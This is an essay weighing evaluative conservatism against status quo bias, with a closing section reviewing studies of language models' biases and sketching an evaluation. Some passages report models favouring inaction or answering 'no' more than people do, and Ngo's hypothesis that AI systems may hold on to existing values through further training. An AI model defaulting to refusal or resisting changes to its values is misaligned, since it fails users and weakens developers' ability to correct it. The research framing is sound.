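### *David*, *Eve* and human nature

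Pugh and colleagues also doubt that mere existence explains much. They think the case for sparing *David* is much stronger than the case for sparing a newly made *Eve*, and they attribute this to *David*'s history with its admirers. Cohen's principle implies that the difference should be small, because *Eve* gains particular value as soon as it exists and *David*'s age does not add to its own. As Quigley notes, Cohen himself wrote that a later version of his essay would put less emphasis on valuable things that now exist.

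Shared history is easier to defend against the charge of bias than bare existence, because one person can describe it and others can ask why it matters. Pugh and colleagues mention Shelly Kagan's example of the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. The pen may be valuable because of its part in ending slavery, but a value-maximiser can also count that history as part of its value.

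Cohen also applied his view to human beings. He wouldn't want to eliminate all our bad traits, such as envy, partly because they help make us the particular creatures we cherish. Pugh and colleagues think this view has an advantage over other objections to enhancement, because it doesn't require Cohen to claim that evolution found the best set of traits. On his view, human nature is worth preserving because it is the nature we have. If we had evolved differently, we would have had the same reason to preserve that other nature.

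This also means that people with almost any nature could use the argument, which is the critic's worry. Pugh and colleagues raise a similar problem about the human life span. A conservative could say that the present span is worth keeping simply because it is the present one. But for most of history, most people died well before 40, and the same argument would have counted against letting them live longer. If it was not a good reason to reject the measures that lengthened their lives, it is hard to see why it would be a good reason not to lengthen ours.

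Pugh and colleagues suggest that the conservative should object only to some kinds of change. All Souls has gained plumbing and electricity without losing its identity, but turning its chapel into a gym would damage that identity. They call changes like the plumbing "organic", meaning roughly that they preserve continuity of form and function and don't break people's sense of a shared past. They admit that the idea is hard to define. Without a better definition, a person with status quo bias can call any change she is used to organic and any unfamiliar one a rupture.

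### When conserving things requires change

People who want to conserve what is valuable sometimes have to change the status quo. Pugh and colleagues imagine Charles, whose pathological envy is straining his marriage to Charlotte. Therapy hasn't helped, so he takes a drug that reduces envy. If his envy is part of the human package, a conservative has some reason to keep it, but a much stronger reason to save the marriage. Pugh and colleagues doubt that Charlotte is disloyal to Charles in wanting this change. Helping a spouse to improve can express love, even though replacing him with a better one would be disloyal.

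Drugs that slowed ageing would likewise preserve memories, hearing and strength that people normally lose. The conservative would want this enhancement, while someone who just liked things to take their usual course would not. Cohen also believed that justice overrides conservatism and that it is unjust for people to be worse off through bad luck. Pugh and colleagues argue that, because nobody chooses their genes, his view of justice may require genetic enhancement for people with fewer talents.

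The philosopher John Danaher, in *An Evaluative Conservative Case for Biomedical Enhancement*, turns this into a general argument:

1. We ought to keep our current set of values, even if a future set might be better.
2. Giving priority to biomedical enhancement can help us keep our current values and protect them from other technologies.
3. Therefore, we ought to give priority to biomedical enhancement.

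Danaher uses "biomedical enhancement" to mean drugs, implants and other technologies that act on the body or become part of it. The threat comes from technologies that do people's work for them. He describes a surgeon who has spent her life acquiring precise skills and a deep knowledge of the body. Her hospital buys robots that are more precise and never get tired, and tells her it no longer needs her. Patients may do better, but she loses work that gave her life meaning. The hospital could instead have invested in drugs that steadied her hands and improved her concentration.

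The surgeon can't keep everything as it is, because she will lose her profession unless she takes the drugs, which would change her body. An income from the state would replace her salary but not her mastery of a skill or her sense of contributing to society. So Danaher's conservative favours enhancement, while a person who mainly dislikes tampering with human biology would refuse it, even if that meant losing her job.

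Danaher assumes the first premise and refers readers elsewhere for its defence. The premise is stronger than Cohen's principle, which gives people only some reason to preserve valuable things, a reason that better medical care could outweigh. Cohen was mainly concerned with particular things, such as a statue or a college, whereas Danaher wants to preserve a whole set of values. He admits it is questionable whether anyone can readily identify such a set. It is also unclear whether an enhanced surgeon would keep what she valued, since some of her pride may depend on having trained her hands without drugs.

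The case separates conservatism from a dislike of altering the body, but not from every form of status quo bias. The surgeon could regard either her unaltered body or her career as the status quo. If loss aversion made her cling to her career, she would accept the drugs just as readily as Danaher's conservative would.

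## How can a principled preference be told apart from bias in people?

Danaher's surgeon would take the drugs whether she is a conservative or merely loss averse. To find out which she is, someone would have to ask her about other choices, on which conservatives and biased people are likely to disagree.

Nebel's rough test for status quo bias is whether a person would still prefer the existing thing if it were not the status quo. Suppose a parish has an old church worth 100, counting everything that might favour keeping it. An architect offers to replace it with a church worth 105 on the same site, and one parishioner wants to keep the old one. If she had to pick one of the two designs for an empty site, she would pick the finer one, so she would not still prefer the old church if it were not the status quo.

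Cohen's conservative also answers no, because an empty site has nothing to preserve. Nebel's question detects a disposition that may or may not be rational, so it can't separate good reasons from bad ones.

Caution also leads people to prefer what they already have. Nebel has only ever owned Apple computers and doesn't know what owning a PC would be like, so he prefers Apple as the safe option. If he had always owned PCs, the same caution would presumably have led him to prefer those.

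The question is still useful because some people will answer yes. A parishioner who would choose the old design even for an empty site thinks it is the better church. She disputes the values of 100 and 105, and we don't need conservatism or bias to explain her preference.

### Questions with different answers

The table below compares three people who want to keep an existing thing even though a slightly better one is available. The biased person is loss averse, prefers inaction or simply leans towards the current option. The conservative accepts Cohen's principle and gives a little extra weight to things that already exist. The cautious person wants the best result and doubts that the change will bring it.

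| Question | Biased | Conservative | Only cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would she also refuse to swap things that are merely useful? | Yes | No | Only if the new ones might fail |
| Would she swap if someone guaranteed the result? | No | No | Yes |
| Does her answer change if the wording presents the new thing as the loss? | Often | No | No |
| Does she say the same about things that strangers own? | Less often, if her bias comes from ownership | Yes, though she may leave it to the people attached to them | Yes, if the risks are the same |
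| Would she act to stop the thing's destruction? | No, if she prefers inaction; perhaps, if she is loss averse | Yes | Yes, while the replacement is uncertain |
| When does her reluctance begin, and does it grow? | Within minutes of ownership | Particular value begins with the thing's existence; personal value grows with shared history | It grows as the thing proves reliable |
| Would she accept a much better replacement? | Yes, but she may ask too much | Yes | Yes |
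| If the swap goes well, does she miss the old thing? | Until she gets used to the new one | Yes | No |

Researchers have run experiments that bear on most of these questions, but nearly always with things that nobody values for their own sake.

### What researchers have tried

The experiments on merely useful things provide half of the comparison in the first row. People held on to mugs, imaginary bonds and electricity contracts, which Cohen's principle gives them little or no reason to keep. Nobody appears to have offered the same people similarly beneficial swaps for both a merely useful thing and one they value for its own sake. The nearest evidence is Tunçel and Hammitt's finding that the gap between selling and buying prices is larger for things like environmental benefits than for ordinary goods. A conservative would expect this, but inexperience also widens the gap, and people have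 less practice at trading clean air than mugs.

Quigley would complicate this, since he thinks people also become attached to things of neutral value. His example is Cohen's favourite pencil eraser, which Cohen did not think especially valuable. A woman who refuses to part with the street lamp outside her childhood home may likewise have a personal reason. The comparison therefore works best with useful things she has no tie to.

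To test the effect of wording, a council could print two leaflets that give the same facts about a plan to replace an old church. One would say that the parish will lose its old church if the plan goes ahead, and the other that the parish will lose its new church if the plan is cancelled. A conservative who values the old church because it exists should answer both the same way, since in both cases the old church exists and the new one doesn't. The leaflets must not change the facts, for instance by saying that the new church is already standing, because that would give the conservative a reason to answer differently.

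Changing the wording reversed people's choices in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, distinguishes such results from priming effects, in which a barely noticeable cue is supposed to change what people think or do. A critic can therefore expect some parishioners to switch sides when the leaflet is reworded, without claiming that trivial cues can change any judgement. But a loss-averse person who knows the old church well may see its demolition as the loss under either wording, and so give the same answer twice. A consistent answer is therefore only weak evidence of principle, though switching is good evidence of bias.

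When Weijers asked students what a stranger should do, instead of what they themselves should do, support for the experience machine rose by 12 points, so some of their resistance concerned their own lives. Cohen's particular value doesn't depend on who owns the thing, so a conservative should also want a distant village to keep its church. Personal value belongs mainly to the people attached to the thing, so where the church's value is personal, she could reasonably leave the decision to the villagers. Even if she wants them to keep it, she may still be biased, because Eidelman, Crandall and their colleagues found that people rate existing and long-standing things more highly even when they don't own them.

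### Would she press a key to save it?

Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission biases*, came closest to testing whether people will act to keep what they have. They gave 50 students five decisions, such as the repayment terms of a university loan or the lending rules of a library. Each decision came in nine versions, which varied both the current option and the option the student would get by doing nothing. When a student chose differently in two versions that differed only in which option required action, the change favoured inaction 72% of the time. When the versions differed only in which option was current, the change favoured the current option 51% of the time, about what chance would produce.

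In another experiment, 25 students learned that the current option would change unless they pressed a key to object. They let the change happen in 27% of the cases where they had earlier chosen the current option on its merits, but objected in only 10% of the cases where they had chosen the other option. Apparently, many people who seem attached to the status quo would not act to keep it, even when acting only means pressing a key.

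Omission bias may not explain all of Ritov and Baron's results. When both options required a key press, students' changes favoured the current option 62% of the time, more than chance would explain.

Ritov and Baron think loss aversion could explain their findings only if people measure losses against what will happen if they do nothing. If so, once the demolition is scheduled, a loss-averse parishioner will see the new church as what she stands to lose, and she too will let the old one go, whereas a conservative would act to save it.

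But nobody values a library's lending rules for their own sake, so Cohen's conservative would have had no reason to press the key either. The experiment would be easy to repeat with a painting or an old building, though nobody appears to have done so.

### History, large gains and regret

The mug experiments show that reluctance to part with something can begin within minutes. Ritov and Baron similarly think familiarity can't fully explain status quo bias, because people show it before they have had time to adapt. Reluctance that begins so quickly can't come from a shared history. It could still come from particular value, since even a newly finished statue has that, but a mug has hardly any.

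Personal relationships are the clearest cases of reluctance that grows with history. In *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, Davies thinks most people are more firmly conservative about these than about other valuable things. A friendship that gives someone no pleasure now may still be worth keeping for its history, usually as long as it might revive. Someone merely biased towards whatever she had might cling just as firmly to a friend she met last week.

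Greater reluctance to replace older things isn't decisive, because people also rate a thing more highly when they believe it is old, and cautious people trust what has lasted. An experimenter could separate these causes by independently varying a building's age and people's involvement with it. If personal value explains the preference, a parishioner should care more about a church built in 1990 where she has sung every week than about a medieval one she has only driven past. If she is only impressed by age, she should prefer the medieval one. Quigley argues that familiarity requires attention, so someone absorbed in her work might live in a house for years and form little attachment to it.

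All three people in the table would accept a large enough improvement, so the size of the gain that would change someone's mind is more informative than a refusal to swap. Researchers have estimated λ many times, but nobody seems to have measured a conservation premium for things people value for their own sake.

Regret is harder to interpret. Ritov and Baron asked 20 students to rank how bad several people would feel after similar misfortunes. In one story, Frank let his investment manager switch his shares, while Henry objected to a switch and kept his shares. Each would have been $1,200 better off if he had decided differently. Students generally thought Henry would feel worse, although his situation had not changed. Across five such stories, 14 of the 20 students mostly thought the person who had acted to keep things as they were would feel worse, and four mostly thought the other person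 would.

A parishioner who voted for the new church and feels bad about it may regret having acted more than losing the old building. A better test is to ask someone who had no part in the decision, and who thinks it was right, whether she still misses the old church.

If people don't regret a change, that doesn't show that their earlier reluctance was a bias. Davies discusses an example that the philosopher Nicholas Agar takes from the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens replace humans with emotionless "pod people" who are satisfied with their condition. Agar thinks it would be a mistake for a human to become one, even if she knew she would have reason to be glad afterwards. A change that alters what people care about can also remove their regret for what they lost.

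### Three parishioners and an old church

Suppose Helen, Martin and Joan sign a petition to keep the old church, though all three accept that its replacement would be slightly finer. The vicar wants to know why they signed.

She asks whether the council may replace the street lamps with slightly better ones, free of charge. Martin and Joan agree at once, but Helen would rather keep the present lamps, although she can't say what she likes about them. The vicar then tells them that the architect has built an identical church in another county, which they can walk round, and that an insurer will pay for any defects. Martin withdraws his signature because his only worry was a leaking roof.

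Next, she tells Helen and Joan that the diocese has signed the demolition contract by mistake, and that work will begin on Monday unless a parishioner fills in a form. Joan fills it in. Helen is sorry about the church but leaves the form on the table. Finally, the vicar asks how good the new church would have to be before they would accept it. Joan says anything above 110, and Helen says at least 200.

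Helen seems biased, Martin cautious and Joan conservative. Real parishioners would be harder to classify. Joan might refuse to give up the lamp outside her childhood home, and Helen might fill in the form because her daughter was married in the church. Someone else might see the building only as a place to worship, and Cohen's principle would then give her no reason to keep it. A person who leaves the form on the table may just be busy. The vicar should give more weight to the pattern of someone's answers than to any single answer.

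People's stated reasons can also help distinguish principle from bias. Suppose a fourth parishioner objects that the parish has just paid for a new roof. The money is gone whichever church stands there, and the roof's remaining usefulness is already counted in the 100. Nebel includes such sunk costs, along with a thing's existence and age, among the considerations that critics regard as irrelevant. If the parishioner has no other objection, she probably isn't relying on Cohen's principle.

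If the parish then votes, the ballot should have a box for each church and no default. Ritov and Baron recommend requiring a decision either way, so that people who prefer inaction don't add to the support for whatever is already there.

### Is the conservative biased about time?

A critic may grant that Joan is acting on a principle but object that the principle is unfair to the future. She gives the old church extra weight because it exists now, and if the parish had already built the new one, she would favor that instead. Samuel Scheffler discussed this objection in a lecture at Oxford. According to the University of Oxford's summary, *Conservatism, Temporal Bias, and Future Generations* (2015), he asked whether this kind of conservatism involves "a form of irrational temporal bias".

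Scheffler argues that it doesn't, again because he thinks people can't be attached to things that have never existed. To be neutral about time, a person would have to be as attached to friends she hasn't met yet as to the friends she has. Since nobody can do this, he finds it hard to see what the alternative to the conservative disposition would be. A critic could suggest giving up attachments altogether. Scheffler replies that this would be an objection to all attachment, and wouldn't show anything wrong with being attached to existing things in particular.

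This argument shows less than Scheffler wants it to, because Joan has an alternative to conservatism. She can't love a church that nobody has built, but she can predict that people will come to love it, and she can give their future love the same weight as the love people feel now. She could keep her own attachments without letting their timing decide the question.

Scheffler could answer that valuing a thing includes seeing special reasons to protect it, so someone who gave her attachments no extra weight would not really be attached. This answer is convincing for friendship. Davies says that anyone willing to abandon her friends for better ones is insincere in calling them friends. The answer is less convincing for a church, since Joan could love the building and still vote to replace it for the sake of people who will use the church later.

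Scheffler (2018) identifies a good way to distinguish conservatism from a mere preference for the present. *Why Worry About Future Generations?* argues that people's disposition to preserve what they value gives them some of their strongest reasons to care about the future of humanity. Valuing something usually includes wanting it to last. The vicar could ask Joan whether it matters if the old church collapses 200 years from now. If she only wanted her own surroundings to stay the same, she would have no reason to mind.

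The critic also can't assume that every preference that depends on time is irrational. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines a patient who wakes in hospital and can't remember whether he had a long, painful operation yesterday or will have a short, painful one later today. Most people in his position would hope they had already had the long one, although it involved more pain. In *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future*, Scheffler (2021) uses Parfit's discussion against the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who thought equal concern for every part of one's life was central to the common idea of rationality. Scheffler answers that most people have robust preferences that conflict with such equal concern.

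Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, observes that people commonly consider some preferences about time rational and others irrational, but that these judgements are surprisingly hard to justify.

### How much should an answer change our minds?

Suppose the vicar thinks it equally likely that a petitioner is acting on principle or from bias, leaving caution aside. Suppose also that 90% of principled people and 80% of biased people would say "keep it". When the petitioner says this, the probability that she is acting on principle becomes

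(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.45 / 0.85, or about 53%.

The vicar learns much more if the petitioner wants to keep the church but is happy to swap the lamps. If 80% of principled people and 20% of biased people would answer this way, the probability rises from 50% to 80%. The figures in this table are all invented:

| Answer | Principled people who give it | Biased people who give it | Probability of principle, starting from 50% |
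|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the church | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| Keep the church but swap the lamps | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Same answer after rewording | 95% | 70% | 58% |
| Different answer after rewording | 5% | 30% | 14% |

The starting probability also matters. If the vicar had read about the experiments and put the chance that her preference was principled at only 20%, her answer about the lamps would raise it to 50%. Two independent answers, each four times as likely from a principled person as from a biased one, would raise a starting probability of 50% to about 94%. But the answers may not be independent, since a petitioner who has just defended the church on principle may want her next answer to sound consistent.

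The least certain figure is the share of biased people who would say "keep it", because experiments suggest very different shares. If 10% of people would choose the lesser church for an empty site, Samuelson and Zeckhauser's equation implies that about 25% would choose it if it were the status quo. The answer "keep it" would then raise the probability that a person's preference is principled from 50% to about 78%.

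Knetsch's students were far more reluctant to switch. About half should have wanted to swap their mug or chocolate, but about 90% kept it, as would happen if 80% always kept what they had and 20% chose freely. People like that would keep the lesser church about 82% of the time, so their answer "keep it" would raise the probability that the preference was principled only to about 52%. The mug result probably exaggerates the bias, because some students may not have cared enough to raise a card. Questionnaires about imaginary investments may understate it, because respondents have never lived with the investments.

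A survey could help separate principled preference from bias. One group would choose between two church designs for an empty site, and another would choose between the same designs after learning that the worse one had already been built. Two more groups would make the same choices about bus shelters. The increase in support for the worse shelter when it already exists would give an estimate of ordinary bias, and any larger increase for the church would need another explanation. Nobody appears to have run such a survey.

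The same arithmetic shows how much the debunking argument weakens the case for evaluative conservatism. Suppose a reader is initially 50% confident that Cohen's principle is true. She thinks a thoughtful person is 90% likely to want to spare a fine old thing if the principle is true and 30% likely if it is false. When she hears that a thoughtful person wants to spare one, her confidence rises to 75%. She then reads the experiments and decides that the 30% should have been 80%, so her confidence falls to 53%.

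Her confidence in the principle doesn't fall below 50%, because a judgement that people would make whether or not the principle is true isn't evidence that it's false. The debunking argument removes most of the support the judgement gave the principle. To lower her confidence further, a critic would need a different kind of evidence, for example that thoughtful people abandon the judgement when the wording changes, or that a value-maximiser can explain the same cases better.

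The argument is therefore a good reply to someone who relies on judgements like the one about sparing *David*. It has much less force against a pattern of judgements that bias would rarely produce, such as Joan's. It also has less force against defences that start from other premises, such as Nebel's appeal to what is good for the things we care about. Its second premise is that bias would lead people to keep the old thing whether or not they had good reason to, and this still hasn't been tested directly on things that people value for their own sake.

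### When a preference has both causes

Joan may be both a sincere conservative and loss averse. Suppose the old church is worth 100 and her principle justifies a premium of 10 for keeping it, but she demands 40. If the new church would be worth 105, she would be right to refuse the replacement even without the bias. If it would be worth 130, the principle doesn't justify refusing, and she refuses only because of her bias. Evidence that she is biased therefore undermines her refusal at 130 but not at 105.

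Someone who refuses at 105 purely out of loss aversion reaches the same verdict for a bad reason. Nebel thinks a preference seems irrational if it responds only to facts that don't matter, even when the preferred outcome happens to be good. Joan's refusal at 105 is different, because she would still refuse without the bias.

A rough way to estimate how much of Joan's preference is bias is to ask her about something merely useful. If she wants a new bus shelter to be 15% better before she will replace the old one, perhaps 15 of her 40 points for the church come from bias. That leaves at most 25 for the principle, assuming her bias is at least as strong for churches as for bus shelters. It may well be stronger, because people seem to react more to large losses than to small ones.

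A task Ritov and Baron used could provide a cleaner measure. Students adjusted one feature of an option, such as how many books a library would lend at once, until it seemed as attractive as the alternative, rather than choosing between the two. Telling them that one option was the status quo made no clear difference to their answers. If parishioners did the same with two churches and still demanded a premium for the existing one, ordinary status quo bias would be a less likely explanation. But with only 25 students, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

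Nebel ends his defence of status quo bias by warning that, even if the conservative principle is true, bias may lead people to give it too much weight and to prefer the status quo too often. He thinks people should be especially careful when the status quo involves injustice or harm.

Suppose the steps of an old church keep out people in wheelchairs, and Joan opposes a ramp because it would spoil the medieval porch. The porch may be worth preserving, but the exclusion isn't. If she never mentioned the porch until someone proposed the ramp, she may have found a reason for a preference she already had. But people also sometimes notice what they value only when they are about to lose it.

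## Would an AI's preference for existing things be a principle or a copied bias?

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from human writing. If people favor whatever is already in place, a model may learn to do the same. So when a chatbot advises a town to keep its old statue, it may be following something like Cohen's principle or copying a human bias.

Showing that the model copied its preference wouldn't settle which, because a model that learned Cohen's principle from Cohen's essays would have copied that too. People also get their principles from parents and books, and nobody calls a principle a bias for that reason. It is more useful to ask what the preference responds to. A model that keeps the statue but replaces the street lamps has picked up a distinction Cohen would recognise, while one that keeps both has picked up something closer to inertia. (A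 model's "preference" need be no more than a stable pattern in its choices. It doesn't imply that the model feels attached to anything.)

### How a preference gets into a model

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in human text. Much of what people write about old buildings, long marriages and family heirlooms favours keeping them, sometimes for good reasons and sometimes out of habit. A model that predicts well will reproduce both kinds of preference, because people often express them in the same words. The text also includes many papers and articles reporting that people are loss averse.

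Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers, or on ratings of its own answers from people or from other models that apply written guidelines. If human raters like advice to leave things alone, the model learns to give it. This stage can also teach habits that people don't have. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes several to this stage, including agreeing with the user and picking whichever option comes first. A model could also learn never to recommend anything drastic, which would protect the statue even if no rater had a view about statues.

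### Can a paper about a bias make a model biased?

Yechiam and Tarabeih tested whether models copy human behaviour even when it is a poor guide. They ran every prompt in 100 separate sessions each of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They first told the models about two imaginary currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and said that people prefer 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a fixed sum and a lottery that paid 10 in one currency or the other. When the fixed sum was 10, 37.5% of the sessions took it when it was in the currency people preferred but not when it was in the other. When the fixed sum was only 5, 17% still did so.

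In the next experiment, the models read that people had chosen 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. Anyone would make that choice if the currencies were worth the same, so it doesn't show that people prefer Tenits. The models still favoured Tenits about as strongly as before, and GPT-4o's written answers always inferred that people preferred them.

Yechiam and Tarabeih then turned to loss aversion. Some sessions read about a made-up experiment in which most people refused a coin toss that would win them $6 or lose them $5. Others read about people who took such bets eagerly, or read a real research paper on loss aversion. Each session then accepted or refused a series of similar bets, which gave an estimate of λ:

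| What the model had read | λ for GPT-4o | λ for Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about loss aversion | 1.09 | Slightly gain seeking |
| 10,583 loss-averse people | 1.26 | 1.74 |
| 43 loss-averse people | 1.22 | 1.74 |
| 10,583 people who liked to gamble | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| Abstract reporting a human λ of 1.96 | 1.79 | 1.17 |
| The same paper in full | 1.52 | Not tested |
| Abstract reporting a human λ of 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

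GPT-4o became more loss averse after reading the abstract of the paper that reports a loss aversion coefficient (λ) of 1.96, even though the paper presents loss aversion as a disproportionate reaction to losses. GPT-4o's own λ rose from 1.09 to 1.79. If that λ applied to statues, GPT-4o would at first have replaced a statue worth 100 with anything worth more than 109, but after reading the abstract it would have required a replacement worth at least 179. A town that kept its statue on principle would have no reason to change its threshold after learning how strangers bet. The models also gave the behaviour of 43 people about as much weight as that of 10,583, although a group of 43 could easily be unusual.

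The prompts that contained real papers included an instruction to answer "using *only*" the information provided. A model that follows this instruction has little to base its answer on except what the people in the paper did, so some of the effect may come from the instruction. The made-up experiments are better evidence, and in those the effect was small for GPT-4o and large for Qwen.

These experiments also changed only what the models read just before answering, not what they learned in training. GPT-4o's training text presumably contained many claims that people have a λ of about 2, yet its λ was only 1.09 when it read nothing beforehand. That counts against the idea that training on the loss aversion literature makes a model strongly loss averse, at least for small bets. In a follow-up, GPT-4o answered all the bets at once rather than one at a time. The reported behaviour then swayed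 it only when the gain and the loss were equal, where loss aversion costs nothing.

### Tests of status quo bias in models

In Pilli and Nallur's chatbot study, people showed clear status quo bias in their choices about the safety budget and the college jobs, but none in their choices about the investments. A more demanding conversation beforehand didn't change this. Pilli and Nallur then gave models each participant's age, sex, nationality and earlier conversation, and asked the models to answer as that participant.

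GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025, showed no status quo bias over the investments, as people had, but showed far more than they did over the college jobs. Pilli and Nallur measured the effect with Cohen's h, which compares two percentages. After the simpler conversation, the people's h was 0.46, about the difference between 40% and 63%, and the model's was 2.78, about the difference between 3% and 100%. Pilli and Nallur had set the models to give their most likely answer every time, which probably explains part of the gap. With that setting, a model that puts the chance of keeping the current job at 60% will keep it every time.

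Prompting GPT-4.1 to be highly susceptible to cognitive biases raised its h for the investments from nearly 0 to about 2.77. A model can evidently act out status quo bias on request, so a biased answer in a role-play is weak evidence of what it would recommend outside the role. GPT-4.1 also gave biased answers when it received only the question, with no participant to imitate, but it may have been recalling the experiments, which are decades old and widely discussed.

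Across six questions, each asked in two kinds of conversation, GPT-4.1 matched the human results on whether a bias was present in 9 of 12 cases. GPT-5, a later model, matched them in 4. Showing a bias that people lack also counts as a mismatch, so the lower score doesn't mean that GPT-5 is less biased.

Huang and colleagues looked for biases inside models as well as in their answers. They asked GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B several groups of questions, each once with something that might trigger a bias and once without. One group covers judgement errors, including status quo bias, omission bias, anchoring on an irrelevant number and the sunk cost fallacy. Its questions come from a set of 30,000 that Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025) built to test 20 models for 30 biases in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*.

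In this group, the trigger moved the answers by an average of 4.3 points out of 100 for GPT-4o-mini, 7.7 for Llama and 2.7 for Qwen. These averages cover the whole group, so the effect for status quo bias alone could be larger, smaller or absent. A warning in the prompt to reason carefully made the judgement errors slightly worse.

Huang and colleagues also tried to remove the biases by changing the numbers a model computes as it reads a prompt. They recorded these numbers under two instructions. One encouraged the model to rely on similar past cases and the other warned against it. They took the average difference between the two recordings, v, and subtracted a multiple of it while the model was answering:

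h′ = h − αv

Here h is the model's original internal state and α sets the strength of the change. Biased answers to the judgement questions fell by 27.9% on average. Llama's general ability hardly suffered, but Qwen lost 19 points on average across 25 other tests. Subtracting a random direction also reduced bias, and the directions Huang and colleagues calculated did only 1.6% better. So their method probably disturbs the answers more than it locates a bias. Their instructions also had nothing to do with the status quo.

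Their definition of bias is a bigger problem for applying the method to conservatism. They count any systematic departure from a computable correct answer as bias. If the correct answer is to choose the statue worth 105, every refusal to swap is an error, whatever the reason. A developer who adjusted a model until it scored well could remove a conservative principle along with the bias.

### Doing nothing and saying no

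The clearest evidence that models lean towards leaving things alone comes from moral dilemmas. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 realistic dilemmas to models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. The preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, lists the models as GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. When a moral rule conflicted with better consequences, the models usually endorsed doing nothing, and did so more often than people did.

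A second study with nearly 500 people confirmed this. Cheung and colleagues also report that, unlike people, all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so those models' advice changed with the phrasing of the question even when the physical action was the same. In PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, Maier said that people should not rely uncritically on such advice.

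A model with a habit of answering "no" could easily mislead someone testing it for conservatism. It would look like a follower of Cohen when asked "Should the town replace the statue?" and like a value-maximiser when asked "Should the town keep the statue?"

Cheung and colleagues also compared models with and without the later training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training probably causes the biases. If so, the omission bias is not simply copied from what people write. The training may reward models for refusing to endorse harm, and in a dilemma the harm an action does is easier to notice than the harm it prevents. Such a model would tell Michelangelo to spare *David*, but would also tell the parish not to fill in the form that stops the demolition.

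By October 2026, none of the models in these experiments was among the strongest available. Most date from 2024, and the newest, GPT-5, came out in August 2025. The gap between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 in Pilli and Nallur's results suggests that findings about one model don't reliably predict how its successor will behave. The experiments concern bets, jobs, budgets and moral emergencies. In none of them does a model have something that is valuable for its own sake and the option to replace it with something slightly better.

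### Would a simpler set of values keep the premium?

A model that did learn Cohen's principle might later lose it. In *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023) describes how an agent can come to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. He compares this to the way physicists treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity. His clearest ethical example is utilitarianism. Someone starts with ordinary moral feelings about honesty, fairness and kindness, and ends up caring mainly about welfare, which explains most of those feelings. They then override the feelings it doesn't explain.

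Ngo thinks the wish for simplicity competes with a tendency to keep the values one already has, which he calls "conservatism". This differs from Cohen's concern with keeping valuable things, and an agent could have either without the other. Ngo suggests several reasons AI systems might be conservative in his sense. Each step of training changes a model only slightly, and earlier layers of the network may be harder to change than later ones. Developers may also slow down changes deliberately, because a model whose values shifted suddenly would be unreliable.

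Training also favours simple solutions, and Ngo describes how a value could disappear as a result. Suppose a model has ten values and nine turn out to be cases of one broader value. The tenth is then an exception that accounts for a disproportionate share of the set's complexity, so further training may discard it.

A conservation premium is a good candidate for the tenth value. Relieving pain, teaching children and making art all fit under "make things better", but the premium doesn't, because it sometimes favours an outcome that the model itself rates as worse. It also rarely affects what the model does. Suppose training includes 100,000 choices, and in only 200 of them the replacement is better than an existing valuable thing by less than the premium of 10. Human raters are divided over these 200 and favour keeping the old thing 60% of the time. A model with the premium gets approval in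 120 of these cases, and one without it in 80. Dropping the premium therefore loses the model 40 approvals in 100,000, or 0.04%. Because the raters disagree, the few cases that support the premium would also look like random error.

The premium might disappear this way even if Cohen were right, since how simple a value is and how often it matters in training do not affect whether it is correct. The premium could also survive in a changed form. If the broader value were "protect what people care about", it would cover the bride's dress and most famous statues, but not a fine statue that everyone had forgotten, which Cohen's particular value would protect.

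Ngo's account is a hypothesis. He wrote that no AI had yet shown this process for explicit, high-level beliefs, and that people seldom simplify their tastes in food the way they simplify their morals. He expects early human-level AI systems to hold on to their values more than people do, because their greater capacity will leave them with less need for simplicity. But a tendency to preserve whatever values a model has would preserve a copied bias as readily as a principle, so a model that still favours existing things after a lot of further training doesn't necessarily have a good reason to.

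### An evaluation a researcher could run

No experiment described so far separates the ways in which a model could come to favour an existing thing, but a researcher could run one fairly cheaply. Suppose a village has a chapel worth 100, counting everything, and can have one worth 105 on the same spot, with an insurer covering any defects. The model says which chapel the village should have. The researcher changes one feature of the story at a time:

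| Feature | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The old chapel is standing | Both chapels are designs for an empty field |
| Wording | The village will "lose" the old chapel | The village will "lose" the new one |
| Ownership | The user lives in the village | The village is in another country |
| Default | The old chapel stays unless the council acts | Builders replace it unless the council acts |
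| Kind of thing | A chapel | A bus shelter |

In the empty field, the default is whichever design the builders will use if nobody objects. The five features give 32 versions of the story. To estimate the premium, the researcher also varies the value of the new chapel, say from 101 to 200, and finds the point at which the model starts to recommend the swap. She should repeat each prompt many times, since one answer doesn't show how close the choice was. People would remember the earlier versions and try to be consistent, but a model can start every version afresh.

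She also has to rule out habits that have nothing to do with chapels. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025), Oh and Demberg found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' moral judgements, and they concluded that some earlier findings about those judgements don't hold. Huang and colleagues found that models picked the first option 77% to 79% of the time in one set of opinion questions, compared with about 37% expected by chance. Suppose a model with no view about chapels picks the first option 78% of the time. It keeps the old chapel in 78% of answers when the old chapel comes first and in 22% when it comes second. A researcher who used only one order would report a strong preference, but averaging both orders gives 50%.

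The remaining controls depend on how developers train chatbots:

- To measure agreement with the user, the prompt has the user favour the old chapel, favour the new one, or give no opinion.
- To avoid the habit of saying no, the question asks which chapel the village should have, and never whether it should replace one.
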